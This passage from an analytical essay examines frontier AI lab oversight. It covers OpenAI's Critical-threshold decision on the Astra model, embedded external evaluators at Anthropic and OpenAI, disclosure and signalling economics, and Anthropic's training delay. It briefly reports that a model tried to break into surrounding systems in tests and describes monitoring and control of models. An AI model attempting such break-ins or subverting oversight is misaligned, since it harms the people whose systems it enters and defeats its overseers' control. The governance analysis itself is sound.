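| What the framework said | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused some training for two weeks after the break-in and held back its largest run for longer, but continued smaller-scale work. Restarted the largest run on 28 August, four days before declaring Astra Critical |
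| "Sufficiently minimize" the risk during development | Isolated research systems, strengthened alignment training and extended monitoring |
| "Sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | Judged on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough |
| Publish test results and information about safeguards for major releases | Published some of both on 1 September and promised more at launch |
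| OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, but still judged Astra under the old text |

The duty to halt is the most demanding rule on paper, but OpenAI controlled when it applied. The duty began when OpenAI decided that the model was Critical and ended when OpenAI specified a standard. OpenAI could continue some training during the 25 days between its warning and its decision because it had not yet ruled that the model had crossed the threshold. By the time it made that ruling, it had also decided that the safeguards were adequate, so the duty to halt may never have applied.

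OpenAI's September announcement says Critical safeguards must "robustly prevent" criminals from using Astra for serious attacks and "rapidly detect and contain" dangerous actions by the model itself. But it doesn't say what test results would have made OpenAI hold Astra back. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in testing. It refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, although other filters might have caught it. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of cases.

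The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had identified this weakness soon after OpenAI published the April 2025 version. It called the new structure more sensible than the old one and welcomed the framework's attention to misbehaviour inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the safeguard sections mostly don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its protections work.

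OpenAI said on 1 September that Astra would be available soon, but that only a small group of testers would at first be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and by early December an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public.

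OpenAI justified the release by citing its own safeguards. It did not cite the rival clause, even though Anthropic had already built a model with strong hacking skills, Claude Mythos Preview.

### Rewriting the rules during the test

OpenAI gave a reasonable explanation for changing the framework. Most of the framework concerned the release of models, and the break-in had shown that training and testing could be dangerous too. Keeping outdated rules after learning of a new danger would serve the public badly. OpenAI wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing text and covers monitoring, alignment and security at every stage. Its interim changes mostly made the rules stricter. It extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools, and required staff to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within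 30 minutes.

But OpenAI had expected to finish an update before it reached this point. Missing that target broke no promise, but it meant the company had to decide what Critical safeguards should be while a valuable model was waiting for release. A standard written in 2025 would have been less informed, but OpenAI would have written it before knowing how much meeting it would cost. OpenAI could also have published a pass mark in August, before it had the final results.

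There was also some doubt about who was applying the rules. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026. On 28 September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to release. The account gives outsiders useful information about OpenAI's current practices but doesn't commit the company to continuing those practices.

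The Astra decision is the best evidence so far that a frontier lab will declare its highest threshold crossed, but it is weaker evidence that the threshold can stop a lab. Declaring Astra Critical led to some delay, extra monitoring and restrictions that annoyed customers, but not an indefinite halt. As Anthropic's safety levels suggested, a lab is more willing to make a declaration when the consequences are milder. Concealment had also become riskier after a public break-in. And by announcing that Astra could defeat well-protected systems, OpenAI showed investors and customers that it had an exceptionally powerful model, which offset some of the drawbacks.

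### A harder threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself would be a more severe test. A model reaches it either by being a better research scientist than any human or by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping that up for several months. The framework again requires a halt until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. Kanchwala reports that Pachocki has warned AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

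With Astra, OpenAI could reduce much of the danger by limiting who could use the model's hacking skills. Limiting access would help less with self-improvement, because the danger comes from the lab's own use of the model. If OpenAI halted, it would give up faster research just when a rival might be about to achieve it. OpenAI would then have its strongest reason to invoke the rival clause. But it would first have to "rigorously confirm" what the rival had built, and a lab using such a model only for its own research might not have told anyone it existed.

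## Outside evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI itself decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough, and outsiders had to take much of the evidence on trust. If they could check such evidence, even a lab that wanted to hide bad news might struggle to, because withholding the evidence would look suspicious. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when a seller can prove how good a product is, buyers conclude that a seller who offers no proof has something to hide.

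### Why silence can give a lab away

Suppose five labs have models with risks of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. Each lab can publish a test result that nobody can fake, or publish nothing. The regulator restricts each model in proportion to the risk it expects, and every lab wants the lightest restriction.

If no lab published, the regulator would assume each had the average risk of 50. The labs at 10 and 30 would therefore do better by publishing. The silent labs would then average 70, so the lab at 50 would publish too. That would raise the average to 80, so the lab at 70 would also publish. Only the lab at 90 would have nothing to gain, and the regulator could work out its risk from its silence. Each lab that publishes makes the remaining ones look worse, a process economists call unravelling. It happens because proof, unlike unverifiable claims, lets a safe lab distinguish itself from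 a somewhat riskier one.

Unravelling stops early if publishing harms the company that does it, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 for companies whose disclosures help competitors. If publishing hurts each lab as much as 15 points of restriction would, the labs at 10, 30 and 50 still publish. But the lab at 70 would improve its rating by only 10 points, from 80 to 70, so it stays silent along with the lab at 90.

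Ronald Dye found another obstacle in 1985: the regulator may not know whether the lab has any evidence to disclose. Let risk be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let *u* be the probability that a lab has no test result. Labs with results publish them if their risk is below some level *t* and hide them otherwise. A lab exactly at *t* must be indifferent, so *t* must equal the average risk of all silent labs. Those with no result average 1/2, and those hiding one average (1 + *t*)/2. Weighting each group by its size gives

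*t* = [*u*/2 + (1 − *u*)(1 − *t*)(1 + *t*)/2] / [*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *t*)],

which simplifies to

*u*(2*t* − 1) = (1 − *u*)(1 − *t*)².

| Chance that a lab has no result (*u*) | Risk above which labs hide results (*t*) | Share of labs with results that hide them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 41% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 24% |
| 1% | 0.91 | 9% |

Legitimate secrets have the same effect. If half of all labs had to withhold their results to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers, the other labs could withhold any result showing a risk above 0.59, and outsiders couldn't tell the two groups apart.

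An outsider who can see inside a lab can therefore be useful even without publishing any results. Labs can hide a result because others don't know whether they ran the test, and the outsider can remove that doubt by reporting that the lab ran it and withheld the result.

Readers also have to be suspicious enough of missing results. In a laboratory disclosure game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders published good results and withheld worse ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a result was missing.

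### What the companies agreed to

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that much of the danger depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. It proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors whose access to a lab is similar to an employee's.

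In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators and proposed that every frontier lab do the same. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. Anthropic gave the team's six members workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

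On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares two of these agreements to Anthropic's arrangement with METR. The details come from EconoTimes, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
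| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Subject | Safety practices, incidents and alignment | Whether models subvert efforts to align or control them | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| What the lab can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
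| What the evaluator can publish | Results of its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment.

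OpenAI chooses the subject, which gives it a good deal of influence over what the assessors can find. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment of the company, though it used free computing. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It also has rules on disclosing conflicts and on "cool off" periods.

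OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Delay can protect the public if the finding is a security hole that others could exploit. But if a lab releases a model during the delay, customers may start using it before they learn about the problem.

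Apollo negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain the limits on its work. It can report that OpenAI's redactions weakened its conclusions. METR and Transluce have similar rights. In Dye's terms, readers then know that evidence exists and that the company withheld it. They still can't tell whether the company was protecting a trade secret or hiding a danger.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models is harder to defend. The Hugging Face attack began during OpenAI's internal testing, so internal models are the ones the public most needs outside evidence about. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. That is a real check within OpenAI, but the public won't know what the committee learned.

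None of this amounts to the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors, but notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The Accord requires only an independent assessment of whether a company's controls work, so OpenAI may be meeting it while falling short of Altman's pledge.

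### What the evaluators have found

METR reviewed Anthropic's work before it had people inside the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answers were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. In earlier research, METR had also found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of the work.

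METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Without METR's review, a reader of the Risk Report would have seen a reassuring conclusion that happened to be right, but would not have learned how weak the support for it was. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

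METR could do this without working from Anthropic's offices. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR could draw on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of an earlier report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. Apart from the redactions METR noted, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

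METR had much deeper access for its November assessment of Anthropic, and the assessment was much more heavily redacted. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

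The main statistical estimate, based on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. These figures are rough, but the public learned more from them than from Anthropic's August report.

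Anthropic said its redactions, which removed most of METR's best evidence, were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The calculation above assumed that the need for secrecy was unrelated to the danger. Here the need for secrecy probably rises with the danger, because the better AI becomes at speeding up AI research, the more a rival could gain from the details. Anthropic would then have the strongest reason for secrecy when the findings were most worrying, so readers can't treat the redactions as reassuring or as proof that Anthropic had something to hide.

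### Who checks the evaluators

An evaluator may also go easy on a company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on its permission to be one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave.

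METR's record so far is evidence against the charge that it is too lenient. It criticised Anthropic's methods in May and got more access in the autumn. But Anthropic could accept those criticisms because METR agreed that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows whether an evaluator would keep its access after concluding that a lab should stop.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Scientists elsewhere could then reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators without knowing their motives. Companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator, and rival labs could copy safety methods that they can't easily discuss with each other in private.

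Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right aim for now, because companies' claims about safety are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or disprove. Even with perfect access, an evaluator at OpenAI could measure what fraction of attacks a safeguard stopped, but not whether that was enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because OpenAI hasn't said how much would be enough. Cotra would rather have evaluators look for new evidence about the danger than check the claims that companies have chosen to make.

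### Employees as a second check

An evaluator can't ask for a document it doesn't know about, so it often needs employees to tell it where to look. Employees can also raise problems when no evaluator is there.

Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It promised to protect them from retaliation and to give them a route to the board for complaints about the officer. It also ruled out agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, such as the exit agreements OpenAI used until 2024. These rules help only if employees can see enough to notice a breach. Anthropic made that less likely in July 2026, when it decided to guarantee its unredacted Risk Reports to 200 people instead of all regular staff.

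A dispute about contact with outsiders ended with OpenAI dismissing three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) recounts OpenAI's first explanation, that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

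The researchers give a different account. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

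Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have had the job of talking to METR and still have told it something OpenAI's rules forbade. OpenAI may have enforced a real rule more harshly because the information embarrassed it. Outsiders can't tell because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the information was. OpenAI could describe the information in general terms and identify the rule without revealing secrets.

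Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. The three researchers said they feared this had already happened. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, saw the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous.

A small calculation shows what fear could do. Suppose an evaluator has a 30% chance of discovering that a lab has broken a promise, and employees independently have a 50% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does is

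1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 65%.

If fear cuts the employees' chance to 10%, the total falls to 37%. Suppose exposure would cost the lab $200 million. By the earlier condition for keeping a promise, the lab would spend up to $130 million to keep its word without that fear, but only $74 million with it. The fall would be larger if the evaluator also relied on tips from employees.

OpenAI's November terms make such tips difficult. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told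 NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some of these rules are reasonable, since a remark in a corridor may be wrong and an unreviewed conversation may give away trade secrets. But an employee who wants to report a problem without the company's knowledge can't safely use this channel.

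### Does outside checking change conduct?

The embedded assessments are too new to show whether they make labs more careful. Other industries have a longer record of checking, or failing to check, their members' promises. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the Canadian chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. The American trade association adopted it in 1988, at first without requiring outside certification or setting explicit penalties for breaking the codes.

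*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. It compared the toxic emissions each plant had to report to the government, weighted by how harmful each chemical was, with those of similar-sized plants in the same industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the industry's self-regulation program. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

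A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed 1,759 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because firms chose whether to join, the researchers used a statistical method to try to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between members and non-members. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9%, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year.

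The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In a sample of 2,963 plants over the same years, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a reduction of 69%. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a pledge without sanctions may still help AI companies prevent thefts of their models or break-ins to their networks, but it would do less about dangers that fall mainly on the public.

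The American association later made outside certification compulsory. Evidence from other programmes suggests this can help. ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, requires an outside audit for certification. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government pollution rules.

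But who picks and pays the auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants hired their own auditors to measure pollution for the regulator. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent other teams to recheck some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

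Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. This more honest auditing also led the plants to cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ).

The comparison with AI is limited. Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant for a bad reading, whereas an embedded evaluator can only report what it finds. Anyone with the right equipment can measure particles in a chimney, but researchers don't have an agreed way to measure whether a model will try to escape human control. Assigning evaluators at random would also be difficult, because there are only a few frontier labs and a few organisations able to assess them.

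Even so, the experiment points to weaknesses in the new arrangements. METR and Transluce avoid one by refusing payment, but the labs still choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Labs could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators. It would be easier to start by rechecking evaluators' work. Anthropic could let a second organisation repeat some of METR's analyses on the unredacted data and publish whether it got the same answers.

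## Anthropic's training delay as a costly signal

A lab that can't prove it is careful may still be able to signal it by doing something a careless lab would find too expensive. The economist Michael Spence set out this idea in his 1973 article *Job Market Signaling*. Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. If studying is harder for less able people, able applicants may get degrees to set themselves apart, even if they learn nothing useful. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model, which may be a signal of this kind.

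### When a cost separates careful labs from careless ones

Suppose a six-week delay costs a careful lab 3 and a careless lab 8, and a lab gains 5 if outsiders believe it is careful, perhaps through lighter regulation or easier recruitment. A careful lab that delays has a net gain of 2. A careless lab would lose 3, so it doesn't delay, and outsiders are right to treat a delay as a sign of care. This works only because the gain lies between the two costs. If the gain were 2, even careful labs wouldn't delay, and if it were 9, careless labs would delay too.

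Suppose the delay lasts only two weeks and the costs fall in proportion, to 1 for a careful lab and about 2.7 for a careless one. Both costs are below the gain from looking careful, so careless labs have a reason to delay too. If 60% of labs are careful and every lab delays, outsiders can only treat each lab as average, which is worth 3 to the lab. That is still slightly more than a careless lab's cost, while a lab that didn't delay would look careless and gain nothing. Every lab therefore bears the cost of delaying, and outsiders still can't tell which labs are careful. With these figures, a delay must last at least 3.75 weeks to deter careless labs, and a careful lab would accept no more than ten.

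A delay signals that a lab is careful only if a careless lab would lose more by delaying. That is plausible, because a careful lab values the safety work it can do in the extra weeks and may keep employees who would otherwise resign. But even a careless lab loses less by waiting if it has a long lead, and a lab with poor security may need the time more than a careful one does. Outsiders who see a lab accept a delay learn that it could bear the loss, but they still have to work out whether that was because of its care, its lead or its poor security.

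### Paying now or paying later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon compared two ways for a government to convince an adversary that it will fight. It can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands with a public commitment that would hurt its leaders politically if they abandoned it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they are penalised only if they back down. This also raises the risk of war, because backing down becomes harder.

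The same trade-off applies to a lab. A lab that sinks 3 on a delay loses 3 even if everyone believes it, while one that accepts a penalty of 8 for breaking a promise loses nothing as long as it keeps the promise. A sunk cost also doesn't change the lab's incentives later, when its leaders may care less about safety.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI and added two kinds of cost. The sender incurs instalment costs over time and can't recover them, as when a lab submits to regular inspections. The sender incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover some of them later, as when research into how models work also improves a lab's products.

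The CSET report "Decoding Intentions" cites Anthropic as one example because it held back the first version of Claude and gave up the revenue from an early launch. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months because the company was unsure of the model's safety properties. Toner, a co-author of the report, was on OpenAI's board when it appeared, so she was praising a competitor. But Anthropic explained the delay publicly only after the fact, which limited its use as a signal at the time.

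### What Anthropic held back

Eadicicco reported the November announcement as a pause in releases, whereas *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay to training. Both accounts are right, because *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described several separate steps.

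| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tests the model and strengthens monitoring and security |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on improving later ones | 14 days after training |

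*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

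The 14-day wait is meant to stop a new model from working on its successor immediately after its training ends. It covers only research on making models more capable, so Anthropic can put a new model to work on safety at once, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on every frontier lab, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and to let an expert agency extend it.

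### What the delay costs

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

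Anthropic's researchers keep working during the training delay, so the next model will start training later but with better methods. Capabilities may arrive almost on schedule even though customers get a new product weeks late. A signal's strength depends on what the sender gives up, so outsiders could learn a good deal about Anthropic from a delay even if it does very little for their safety.

The 14-day wait may eventually set Anthropic back more than it does now. If Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI research became automated, Lifland's model predicts that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

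Häggström (2026) makes a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If people lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude, the wait delays that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do, and he objects that Amodei won't adopt even the 60-day wait unilaterally. This is a strong moral criticism, but a wait can still work as a signal if it costs enough that a careless lab would refuse it.

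Anthropic gave up less by delaying than it appears. OpenAI, a close rival, had already lost time by delaying training of its own most powerful models in September. Investors also did not obviously object. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before, were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Other news may explain the rise, but if investors were rewarding the delay, it would be a weaker signal, because a careless lab would also take a step that investors reward.

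Moving staff may cost Anthropic more than the delay. InfoQ reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, including several senior leaders, from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring. It planned to move more than 100 others and expected the changes to last. The moves impose what CSET calls instalment costs, which Anthropic will keep paying after its next model starts training.

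### Would Anthropic have waited anyway?

Outsiders know that no new model has appeared, but not whether Anthropic was ready to start training one in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

Suppose outsiders initially think that Anthropic is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful lab would certainly announce a safety delay. A careless lab would announce one only if its training was going to be late anyway, which happens 40% of the time. After the announcement, the probability that the lab is careful is

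0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 71%.

So the announcement is evidence of care, even though the delay might be a scheduling slip presented as a safety measure. If someone independent confirmed that training had been ready to start, that explanation would be ruled out, and the probability that the lab in this example is careful would rise to 100%. METR's embedded evaluators may be able to check this. Anthropic could let them publish the original start date, how much computing power it had reserved, and what it used that power for instead.

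Another commenter replied that an employee would probably blow the whistle if Anthropic was using the statement to hide that it was racing ahead. That makes inventing a delay risky. It would be safer for a company to delay for several reasons and announce only some of them, because few employees would know which reason had mattered most.

Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait. Its next model would be very expensive to build and could be stolen, and the company says it used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a leading lab will wait for safety research purely to protect its profits if the danger is high enough. Waiting for such reasons can still make the public safer, but outsiders learn less from it about what Anthropic would do if safety and profit conflicted.

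### What happens in January

The delay imposes an up-front cost on Anthropic but does little to restrict its later choices. Amodei did not publish a standard that the company's security must meet before training begins. Anthropic could start training in January after modest security improvements or wait until March, and either would be consistent with what he wrote. The dropped pause pledge had the reverse problem, since it had no up-front cost.

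The 14-day wait is a little more binding because its length is exact. But Anthropic adopted it "as an experiment", and the company decides which models advance the frontier and when their training has finished. It also has to separate safety research from capabilities research, which is difficult because a tool that helps researchers run experiments faster is useful for both. Anthropic has said it will announce any change to the length of the wait, which at least makes it harder to weaken the commitment quietly.

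A trigger fixed in advance would bind Anthropic more tightly. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research and other developers pause related work until they meet safety thresholds. The weakest version is voluntary and relies on public pressure. Anthropic could adopt part of this scheme alone by naming the security tests it must pass before pretraining.

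### Marketing and favourable regulation

Some critics think the talk of slowing down is mainly good for business. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, described existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department. He also wrote, about Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Amodei acknowledged in the essay that people had accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means getting rules written to suit one's own company.

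Amodei openly says that safety attracts staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, so that those companies will adopt the same practices. In Spence's theory, this benefit doesn't undermine the signal, because nobody would send a signal without a reward. But the size of the reward matters. If publicity and favourable laws raised the gain in the earlier example from 5 to 9, a careless lab would accept a loss of 8 to get it.

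Amodei wants rivals to adopt Anthropic's practices, but if every lab adopts a practice, outsiders can't use it to tell which labs are careful. The public might still be better off, because if every frontier lab waited 60 days before using a new model to build the next, outsiders would have more time to respond to new dangers.

David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic more specifically, according to InfoQ, of circulating draft legislation in Congress that covered any model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, although the most advanced models now use about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Sacks argued that because Anthropic's threshold was cumulative, a small company that adapted a freely available model could face the same audits and embedded evaluators as a giant. Amodei maintains that the rules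 he supports fall wholly or disproportionately on frontier companies. If so, Anthropic would lose nothing by accepting a higher threshold, and its response to such an amendment would be better evidence of its motives than either man's description of them.

Amodei's other legislative positions are harder to explain as self-protection. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and doesn't want compliance with a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking the lightest regulation would ask for the opposite. This doesn't fully answer Sacks, since strict rules can also favour large companies that can afford to follow them. Mowshowitz supports both positions but is less impressed by Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. He thinks the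 company sometimes does so, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

### OpenAI's principles of the same day

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed two principles for the industry. They said labs should set "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI can become, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than have humans lose control of the future.

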